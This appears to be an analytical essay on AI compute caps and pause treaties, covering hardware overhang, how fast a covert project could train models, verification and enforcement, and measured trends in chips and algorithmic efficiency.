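Advocates of a pause also reply that overhang matters little compared with the automation of research. Once AI systems do nearly all the work of improving AI, they argue, progress could accelerate so much that a backlog of chips would make little difference. Forethought's analysis gives a reason to doubt this. Automated researchers need compute to run and to test their ideas, so a large stock of chips could make progress accelerate even faster. The reply holds only if automated research depends little on the amount of compute available.

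A breakthrough in methods could produce a lead without many chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason, partly because a sudden advance might give little warning. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies to such worries that new designs needing far less compute than frontier models have seldom appeared, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason to expect more of them. A fixed cap does give a reason, because developers who are barred from training larger models have more to gain from improving small ones. The historical rate may therefore be a poor guide to a world under a cap.

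### Racing ahead as a remedy

The website of *If Anyone Builds It*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls it suicidal to race ahead to prevent a backlog of chips from forming. It argues partly that steady growth in inputs can have sudden effects. Intelligence rose gradually over generations from chimpanzee level to human level, yet too fast for other animals to adapt to people in any meaningful way. An AI may also have a lot of room to discover more efficient methods, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a human being runs on about as much power as a large light bulb.

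The other part of the objection is about alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI robustly care about what its designers want, and that building stronger AIs as early as possible does not provide that knowledge. Altman would presumably disagree, since according to the 2023 statement, safety research will benefit from experiments during a slow takeoff.

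Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse Altman of using the overhang argument as an excuse, citing his later rush to build dramatically more computing hardware. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* makes a similar charge. The charge is relevant to Altman's consistency, because a person who fears surplus chips has a reason not to increase the supply, but it is irrelevant to whether surplus chips are dangerous.

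The analogy with human evolution gives no estimate of how fast AI would advance, but it does show why smooth growth in compute might not bring smooth growth in what AI can do. None of this refutes the claim that a cap creates an overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a global ban that, in Bostrom's summary, would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would limit the hardware and algorithms available to a violator, if governments managed to enforce it.

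### Leaving the chips in place

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is less strict about hardware. They concede that leaving existing chips in place may make the breakout time "too short" for others to intervene. They accept this risk partly because they want a treaty that governments might sign, and they admit they may not have found the best balance.

Scher and colleagues rest their defence on strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce the rules, so they insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, in reply to the argument that old chips can be ignored because new ones will soon far outnumber them. If 100,000 hidden chips are enough for a dangerous run, they remain enough when the world's total has grown tenfold.

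They also want the treaty soon. They wrote in 2025 that large secret data centres run by states probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see the strategic value of AI. The United States and China could not manage alone either. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their second concession about methods is that the plan relies on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute, and they see early signs that this may be changing.

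Much therefore depends on the response to a violation, and Forethought's criticism of Plan A is useful here. Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival power could destroy them. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. A government that caught the other cheating would cut off the messages and attack the data centres.

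Forethought doubts that governments could detect violations quickly and reliably if a defector tried to deceive them, and warns that a delay of several days could be too long. A defector could also disable the shutdown mechanism, defend the sites, or copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its chips. Forethought is most concerned that the other side might choose not to act. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, but in Plan A the penalty is itself a strike on the violator's data centres, so the same fear would deter enforcement. By the 2030s the targets would include chip factories and robots, and hence most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that governments might have to let highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval.

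Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, members would probably have more time to respond to a violation than the days Forethought describes. The agreement aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, so a violator would first have to train better models, and it would allow limits on chip production. Forethought's timescale assumes AI on the brink of an intelligence explosion and, by 2040, ten thousand times as much compute. Members could be just as reluctant to act, though, because sabotage or military strikes against a nuclear-armed state would risk enormous consequences on uncertain evidence.

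### A long freeze or a limit raised in steps

*Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff*, an essay by the LessWrong writer Raemon, compares two plans that both begin with governments moving AI chips to places that are easy to monitor. In a global shutdown, nobody may use those chips to develop more capable models, though people might still run existing ones. In a controlled takeoff, development continues slowly, and researchers use each generation of AI, under tight control, to help with alignment. A fixed cap resembles the shutdown, and a cap raised in steps resembles the controlled takeoff. Raemon leans towards the shutdown but considers either plan far better than the present course.

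One reply to the essay is that a shutdown might end after some years, and developers would then move quickly through the remaining levels of capability at about the same risk as before. An election, a leader's death or a shift in power between countries could end it. Verification could become harder if states invested in hidden data centres, or if researchers made progress through experiments too small to ban. A controlled takeoff, if it worked, would slow progress through all the remaining levels.

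The treaty by Scher and colleagues set off a similar dispute. People who prefer gradual increases agreed that the world might need to wait decades, but objected to planning as if it certainly would. Alignment researchers need compute, money, talent and capable models to study and use as assistants, as well as more time. Supporters of a freeze tend to think that any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust, and Scher and colleagues agree. They argue that early AGIs might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would bring more risk. Developers would also have to make those systems trustworthy or get useful work out of untrustworthy ones, and Scher and colleagues consider either unlikely.

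Bostrom's model favours a late pause, once developers have a system they could deploy as an AGI, because researchers can then study the real system. He assumes that safety research would progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. Under those assumptions the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Because he assumes the early burst of progress, the result is not evidence that it would occur. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because, once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, inspectors must control its use as well as further training. A thief would then need only a copy of the model and the chips to run it.

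Gradual increases have a clear advantage against a rogue project because a given number of hidden chips becomes less valuable as the lawful frontier rises. Some supporters illustrate this with a world that has dismantled its chip industry. By 2040, talks about restarting AI development have stalled, and a secret project with 100,000 chips has improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold since 2030. It may be only a few years from automating AI research, with no lawful project ahead of it. Under Plan A, the same chips would give it little strategic advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That reassurance does not apply under a fixed cap, where the open projects stand still.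 Even for Plan A, *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's intuitions differ and that substantial uncertainty about covert projects remains.

Supporters of a freeze answer that governments able to control the pace of development could still choose a slow increase later. The treaty's governing body could approve larger runs once developers had produced convincing evidence of safety, and could grant more compute to alignment researchers who showed they needed it. The two plans then look similar, except that a freeze has to last until larger runs are approved. One supporter of gradual increases reported that the agreement often broke down in war games about such a freeze, and favoured measures to make leaving harder. This person did not give the number of games, their rules or the reasons for the failures, so the report is weak evidence about how real governments would behave.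 It also doesn't clearly favour gradual increases, which depend on similar inspections and on rivals' willingness to hold back.

According to Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The letter asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The first step in a follow-up proposal is for companies to disclose, in a form others can verify, how they allocate their compute. Officials who planned to raise a cap in steps would need this information to judge when to raise it again.

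Forethought proposes a different kind of gradual increase, in which governments stop the construction of data centres and chip factories and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. A violator would then find much less unused hardware. The drawbacks are that new methods reach secret projects more easily than chips do, and that progress through software may be harder to keep safe. Developers with less compute may turn from very large models that reason in readable text to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which route is safer but would start with software, because governments could add hardware later if the software route went badly. If they built the hardware first and then found they could not police it, they would have to persuade its owners to destroy it.

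## Calculations of how far and how fast a rogue project could get

After a halt in large training runs, training compute could either resume growing at its old pace from where it stopped or jump to the level it would have reached without the halt. If the largest run before the halt used C FLOP, runs had been growing by a factor of g each year, and the halt lasted T years, the largest run at the restart would use C FLOP on the first path and C × g^T FLOP on the second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, after a three-year halt, the second path would start with about 69 times as much compute as the first.

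AI Impacts describes both paths in *Cruxes for overhang* and offers a thought experiment for choosing between them, in which somebody carries out a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018. If the model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, chips and money are enough for a leap. If it would have been much worse, developers also need methods and experience that take years to build up. AI Impacts expects experience to help, since a run of 10^28 FLOP should go better for a team that completed one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue and attract researchers, which speeds up further progress, and developers would miss out on this during a halt. A full jump to the old trend is therefore unlikely.

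Building the computing clusters also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product. At that rate, a 69-fold jump would add nearly two years. This constraint is weaker under a cap that doesn't restrict inference, because the clusters may already exist.

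If a rogue project can jump straight to the pre-cap trend, lawful developers with more chips can do the same once they decide to respond. If no one can, the rogue project gains less from its chips, but lawful developers also need longer to respond.

### Testing an estimate for a three-year pause

The critic who suggested that a three-year pause could make the next run 32,000 times larger multiplied three factors:

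64 (chips) × 64 (methods) × 8 (spending) = 32,768.

For chips, the critic compared two Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 3090 and 4090, and assumed the newer one was four times faster at inference. Three more generations at that rate would give a 64-fold speedup. But Nvidia released the two cards about two years apart, so three years would bring only one and a half generations, or an 8-fold speedup. Inference speed on a gaming card is also only a rough guide to the cost of training in a data centre.

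The factor for methods, another 64, implies a fourfold gain each year, which is plausible; a threefold gain would give 27. But if research stays legal, capped runs benefit from new methods throughout the pause, so there is no backlog to release when it ends. Even without the factor for methods, the critic's figures give a jump of 64 × 8 = 512 times, far above the 69 times that the long-run trend would give.

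The most doubtful factor is spending, which the critic assumed would double every year of the pause. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, describes a "ramp-up" phase in which runs grow because developers spend more and chips get cheaper. Spending later reaches a ceiling, after which runs grow only because computation gets cheaper. If a pause begins in this later phase, the spending factor is close to 1. That ceiling may not be very far away, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

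If chips contribute a factor of 8 and spending a factor of 1 to 8, the first run after the pause would be 8 to 64 times larger than the last lawful one. The top of this range is close to the trend figure of 69. A 64-fold jump is large, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the factor of 32,000.

Gloor also concludes from the two phases that larger runs now can make later progress more gradual only if transformative AI needs so much compute that it arrives after spending has peaked. If it arrives while spending is still rising, Gloor argues, there is ample room to scale up with or without larger runs now, and those runs mostly make it arrive sooner.

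### How long a secret run would take

A rogue project has to work with the chips it can get. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the time it needs for one run:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip).

Scher and colleagues allow 16 H100s a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which implies 10^15 useful FLOP per second from each chip. This is about half the H100's specification for 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1.979 × 10^15. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which implies a slightly higher useful speed of 1.3 × 10^15. Both speeds are optimistic for an inexperienced team. A project that used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% efficiency would get about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second from each chip, and its runs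 would take two and a half times as long as those in the table, which assumes 10^15.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 20,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 300 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |

A project with 10,000 chips could therefore complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than this was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In a full year the same chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 3 times a cap of 10^26 and 300 times the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. The project would need more than three years to reach the cap of 10^27 that Aguirre favours.

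The project would need a million chips to train a model with 10^28 FLOP in four months. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, though hiding that many in one working cluster would be a separate problem.

Running the chips for longer helps only up to a point, because a project that waits can start with better methods. If methods improve threefold a year and the set of chips is fixed, a run that must finish by a given date should last about eleven months. A longer run would have to start with older methods and would end up with less effective compute. For the same reason, spending two years to reach 10^24 FLOP on 16 chips would be a poor plan unless the research restrictions in the MIRI draft were slowing the improvement in methods.

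The breakout time is longer than the training run because the project first has to connect the chips, prepare the data and test its software, and it may have to restart a run that fails.

### Five years of better methods

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a rate based on measured trends, they will be 243 times as efficient after five years. Training a model to a capability that once required 10^26 FLOP would then take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A project with 10,000 chips could train such a model in 11 hours, and one with 16 chips, the most the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could do it in about 300 days.

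These results are very sensitive to the rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the rate at about 3.5-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

| Yearly gain from methods | Gain after five years | FLOP now needed for the 10^26 capability | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
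| 2-fold | 32 | 3 × 10^24 | 4 days | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 243 | 4 × 10^23 | 11 hours | 300 days |
| 3.5-fold | 525 | 2 × 10^23 | 5 hours | 140 days |
| 10-fold | 100,000 | 10^21 | 2 minutes | 17 hours |

Sixtyfold annual progress in training efficiency for five years would let a single H100 reproduce the original model in about two minutes. This is not a forecast, because even if methods have improved very quickly over some periods and for some capabilities, that pace would not necessarily continue for five years. Even at threefold annual progress, the estimated training time for 16 chips could be too short, because some of the measured gain may come from methods that help only in large runs and would do little for a small cluster.

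A cap might also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many of a set of past innovations would have fitted under caps of various sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. On that evidence, a cap without research restrictions would leave the threefold rate roughly unchanged, although a count of past innovations cannot show how researchers would behave if large runs were illegal.

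Cheaper chips help a small project as well. In an older forecast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that better methods and hardware together would cut the cost of training a model of a given capability about a thousandfold in five years. MIRI's estimate of around $1 million for 10^24 FLOP implies around $100 million for 10^26. A thousandfold fall would bring that to $100,000, which many groups that nobody would think to watch could afford.

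### Danger and lead

Whether a rogue project's model is dangerous at all depends on its effective compute. How far it is ahead of what others may lawfully train depends on

lead = (rogue FLOP ÷ cap) × (gain from rogue methods ÷ gain from lawful methods).

Suppose that in the cap's fifth year somebody runs 10,000 chips for a year, using public, legal methods. The run has about 8 × 10^28 effective FLOP, 243 times as much as the same chips would have given when the cap began. Better methods don't increase its lead over the largest legal run, however, because legal projects can use them too. The lead is still 300-fold under a cap of 10^24 FLOP and threefold under a cap of 10^26. If effective compute would otherwise have grown tenfold a year, a 300-fold lead is worth about two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a threefold lead about half a year.

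The second ratio changes when knowledge is unequal. If methods improve threefold a year, a secret project that is two years behind loses a factor of 9, which cuts its lead from 300 to about 35. A private discovery as valuable as the transformer, worth a factor of about 7, would instead increase the lead to about 2,200.

The calculation is more complicated if the cap is below the compute used to train existing models, because people can keep using those models. Suppose the best of them used 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24. In the first year, a rogue run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is only 3 times ahead of the best lawful model. New lawful models need about four years of better methods to match the old one. During those years the rogue project can apply each improvement to a large new run, while its rivals still rely mainly on a model trained with old methods. Its lead therefore grows from 3 times to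 300 times before levelling off. Any permitted post-training of the old models would narrow the gap somewhat.

After the same four years, a legal training run reaches the capability of the original 10^26 model. If that level is dangerous, the cap has stopped working without anyone breaking it. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

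### How quickly others could respond

Training time would hardly delay a large company or state that decided to match a rogue model. Epoch AI infers from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. In theory, that is enough for 10^26 FLOP in 16 hours. Most of the delay would come from detecting the violation, deciding what to do and preparing the run.

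If inspectors discover a 116-day rogue run after 60 days, governments take 30 days to suspend the cap, and developers need 30 more to prepare, the lawful model is ready about five days after the rogue one. If nobody notices the run until the rogue model is in use, the same steps leave its owner about two months ahead. Developers could shorten that lead by keeping code and data ready for a large run, but this would also make it easier for any of them to break the cap.

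Only some states could respond in this way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. American developers could quickly use more compute than a small private project, or a covert one in most countries. If the United States were the violator, no other state would have more chips. If the rogue model were dangerous regardless of what other models existed, training a second one would not remove the danger, so states would have to stop the run instead.

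*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), contains the most detailed calculation of the time available. In its scenario, two countries pause AI development when the leader is six months ahead, just as AI becomes able to automate machine-learning engineering. The stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, and at some point the follower secretly resumes development. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

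A year into the pause, the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips for research while the gap in capability stayed the same. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start.

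Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a violation. With m expected findings per month and w months in which to respond, inspectors catch the violator in time with probability

1 − e^(−mw).

With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter the follower at the start. The required monitoring rises as w shrinks, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A 32% chance of detection would do little to reassure anyone who thought a single successful violation would be catastrophic. By Gan's formula, a 90% chance would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example.

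Those payoffs are invented, so the months are only illustrative. The shrinking response time is a more robust result, since it follows whenever the gap is fixed and research capacity grows. It is less clear whether a shorter response time decides the outcome. In Gan's model, a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months is overtaken by the follower but still finishes first, at month 39.6, because its own research is so much faster. Being overtaken for a while is a disaster only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

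Gan also tries a version with the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart and race, so its threat to respond is not credible for the first six months. Forethought worries that governments would not carry out their threats, and that problem arises in this model even though both sides are perfectly rational.

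In Forethought's calculation, stored chips make an intelligence explosion about 600 times faster by 2040, which would leave governments almost no time to respond. A commenter on Forethought's analysis objected that more chips cannot shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week to show a result, the researcher must wait a week however much compute is available. If such waiting makes up a tenth of a year-long process and the rest runs 600 times faster, the whole process takes about 37 days instead of less than one. Governments could do much more in 37 days, though a rogue project might find ways to avoid some of the waiting.

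### Simulations of a compute freeze

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "automated coder", a system that fully automates coding. One of its developers used it to test what would happen if compute for training and research experiments stopped growing. In the default forecast, using one team member's assumptions, the automated coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later.

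If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039, and the step to superintelligence takes well over five years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, and superintelligence follows about four years later. A freeze stops developers from adding chips but lets them keep using the ones they have, so it delays progress much less once they have most of the compute they need.

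The developer explained the first result with a simplified version of the model. Ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, while a hundred times as many coders working in parallel multiply it by only two or three. Growing compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stops growing, progress in methods gradually slows towards 30% of its default pace and averages about half the default pace over the period. Training runs also stop growing, so overall capability advances at about a quarter of its default speed.

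The calculation depends heavily on the 2.5, which comes from interviews and surveys. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR found the AI Futures Model's general conclusions fairly robust to simplification, but called its own estimates of algorithmic progress highly uncertain. METR did not test the freeze. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. If the automated coder is closer than the 2030 baseline assumes, a 2027 freeze would look more like the simulated 2029 freeze.

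Neither run simulates a training cap, under which companies could keep buying chips for smaller experiments. Whitfill and colleagues provide an equation that separates the two effects. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. In their model

growth in time horizon = k × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experiment compute),

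where k and r are constants, and the second term represents progress in methods. A freeze removes the first term at once and the second gradually. A cap removes only the first for lawful developers, provided that their experiments stay below the limit.

Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, so better methods supply a little under half of the total growth. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By a rough estimate, they would double about every fifteen months under a cap, so lawful AI would keep improving much faster than in the simulated freeze of 2027. The equation assumes that compute, never the supply of researchers, limits progress in methods, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the equation's implications on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and describe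 the results as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The freeze more closely matches the situation of the rogue project itself. If the project is limited to a fixed set of hidden chips, its experiment compute does not grow either, so its own research slows down and it comes to depend on methods published elsewhere. The AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to a covert Chinese programme with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has some 200 million. In its scenario, the programme needs more than ten years to make the progress that the leading developers, racing without restraint, would have made in about one.

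## Measured trends in chips, algorithms and the gap between leaders and followers

Researchers can check some premises of the overhang argument against data. The world keeps adding computing power, and algorithms keep improving. But all the measurements come from years without a cap, and a cap would remove some of the reasons to buy chips and some of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

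### Chips and the largest training runs

Most of the figures come from the research group Epoch AI. The table combines its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, with a chip count from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* and the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

| Measure | Latest estimate |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | about 20 million H100-equivalents |
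| Growth in the computing power sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year |
| Growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49-fold a year |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Largest known training run (xAI's Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Growth in the compute of frontier training runs | 5-fold a year |

The chip counts are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges that mostly span a factor of about two. It compares chips by their rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which real workloads may not reach, and it does not subtract retired chips. Growth has slowed. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. The total stock still tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports 2.6-fold growth in capacity over a more recent year, a rate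 that would bring the stock to around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

The figure for the largest run is a minimum because developers have disclosed little about runs since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If the fivefold trend has continued, the largest run by December 2026 used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Existing hardware could exceed even the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP. The largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, could perform 13 times that much computation in a hundred days, assuming an optimistic 10^15 useful FLOP per second per H100-equivalent.

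The size of the first training run after a cap could depend much more on money than on better chips. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. After a five-year halt, the old budget would buy a run about seven times as large as before. Five years of growth at the old rate would have made runs about 3,000 times as large, and matching that would take about 400 times the old budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so a budget 400 times as large would be about $200 billion.

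The old trend could not have lasted much longer in any case. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips doubles each year. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to run out of room to increase this share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total chip production. Training compute would then grow more slowly than it has since 2020 even without a cap, so developers would have less catching up to do after a long cap ended.

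### How much demand for chips would remain

Supporters of a pause argue that a cap would slow chip production by removing customers. The direct effect looks small, because developers use most of their chips for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Using IPO filings from two smaller Chinese companies, they estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

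Research as a whole uses around 60% of AI companies' compute, according to reports that the compute researcher Lennart Heim cites in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Multiplying these shares suggests that their final training runs occupied about

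0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3%

of the world's AI chips. Even if those developers gave up all their research, they would free less than 30%. A cap's direct effect would lie somewhere between, since it would also make some large experiments illegal and others pointless.

In 2026, other customers would probably have taken any chips freed by a training cap. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours that spring, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on new computing capacity. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30%.

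Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Its estimates of the levels are much less certain, ranging from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second for demand and from 500 million to 20 billion for the capacity of Nvidia's newest chips.

Demand might not keep growing like this under a long cap. Much of the recent growth came from coding and other agentic work, which people started to buy on a large scale once models were good enough at it. If lawful models improved more slowly, fewer new uses would appear, although people could keep finding uses for existing models. Measurements from a period of rapid improvement can't separate the demand that comes from better models from the demand that comes from finding more uses for existing ones.

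The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending on them stopped rising. If spending stayed constant from the start of the cap while performance per dollar kept rising 1.49-fold a year, the stock would be about 13 times larger after five years, compared with about 100 times on the current trend. If spending instead halved when the cap began, the stock would still grow about sevenfold.

These projections assume that chips will keep improving at the same pace even without a growing market, which may not happen. Part of the past gain came from lower-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little room to go further. Over the longer period since the early 2010s, performance per dollar doubled only every two and a half years. At that rate, constant spending would increase the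 stock about eightfold in five years.

Construction times help determine when each side of the demand argument is right. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Factories already under construction when a cap began would keep adding to supply for several years, as critics of a pause expect.

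The effect on later factories could be larger. Heim says that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built factories without enough customers to keep them about 80% busy. A manufacturer in that position would probably cancel planned factories if it expected a long cap, and restarting those plans would take years. Lower demand therefore weakens the overhang objection only a little in a cap's first few years, but more in years six to ten.

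### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers infer the rate of algorithmic progress by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. The rate can't be measured from sales records.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the standard early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using data on 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date, and counted the improvement that came with later dates as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. However, later models also tend to be larger, so some of the measured progress may come from size rather than better methods. A critic who corrected for this thought the 22,000-fold estimate might be about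 ten times too high.

Another approach is to find models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses many tests to place models on a common capability scale. One of its direct comparisons gives gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of around 0.4.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about sixfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Barnett's range is the widest, from threefold to sixtyfold.

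The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Some track how well a model predicts text, while others track scores on mathematics or programming tests, which can jump when developers improve the training that follows the main run. By one estimate, the change to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about a tenfold increase in the main run's compute, though such models cost much more to run. A study that includes this change will find faster progress than one that covers only the main run.

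Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones, which is called distillation. A small model trained this way may match an old test score with very little compute, but only because somebody has already trained a large model. Developers who comply with a cap could still distill models trained before it, but this would help them less in surpassing those models than in matching them.

### Gains that appear only at scale

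In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual improvements. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older LSTM design, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with rough allowances for untested improvements, the total gain was below 100-fold.

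The missing progress seems to depend on the size of the training run. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical notable run in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. Developers gained another 3.7-fold at that size by dividing extra compute more evenly between larger networks and more data, and 2.6-fold from improvements that help equally at any size. The three gains multiply to roughly 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two, which depend on size, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

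The experiments used networks with at most 29 million parameters, so the large figures come from extrapolating a trend across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also cover no methods after 2023 and leave out reasoning. But the main idea does not depend on the exact numbers. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing as developers scaled up, without any new invention, and this growth appears as new progress in studies that use old models as their baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers of the same size.

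A cap would end this automatic part of the gain for developers who obey it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. The size of the slowdown depends on the level of the cap. Even under the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, a new method as good as the transformer could still show most of its value, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer has a 352-fold advantage at about 1/77 of that compute.

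Although the gains from better methods depend on the size of the training run, a rogue project with few chips could still use most of what researchers had learned by 2023. Methods may have improved only 20-fold over about a decade at 10^16 FLOP, but 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week. Only methods that need still larger runs would be out of reach. A rogue project with thousands of chips would have an advantage because it could use methods that work best far above the cap.

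Researchers would first have to find those methods. Under a cap, they might discard an improvement that pays off only in very large runs, because it can look unimpressive or even harmful in small ones. An earlier count of past innovations suggested that caps alone would not slow the search dramatically, because most of the experiments would have fitted under them. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since researchers who can legally run an experiment may still fail to recognise what its results mean.

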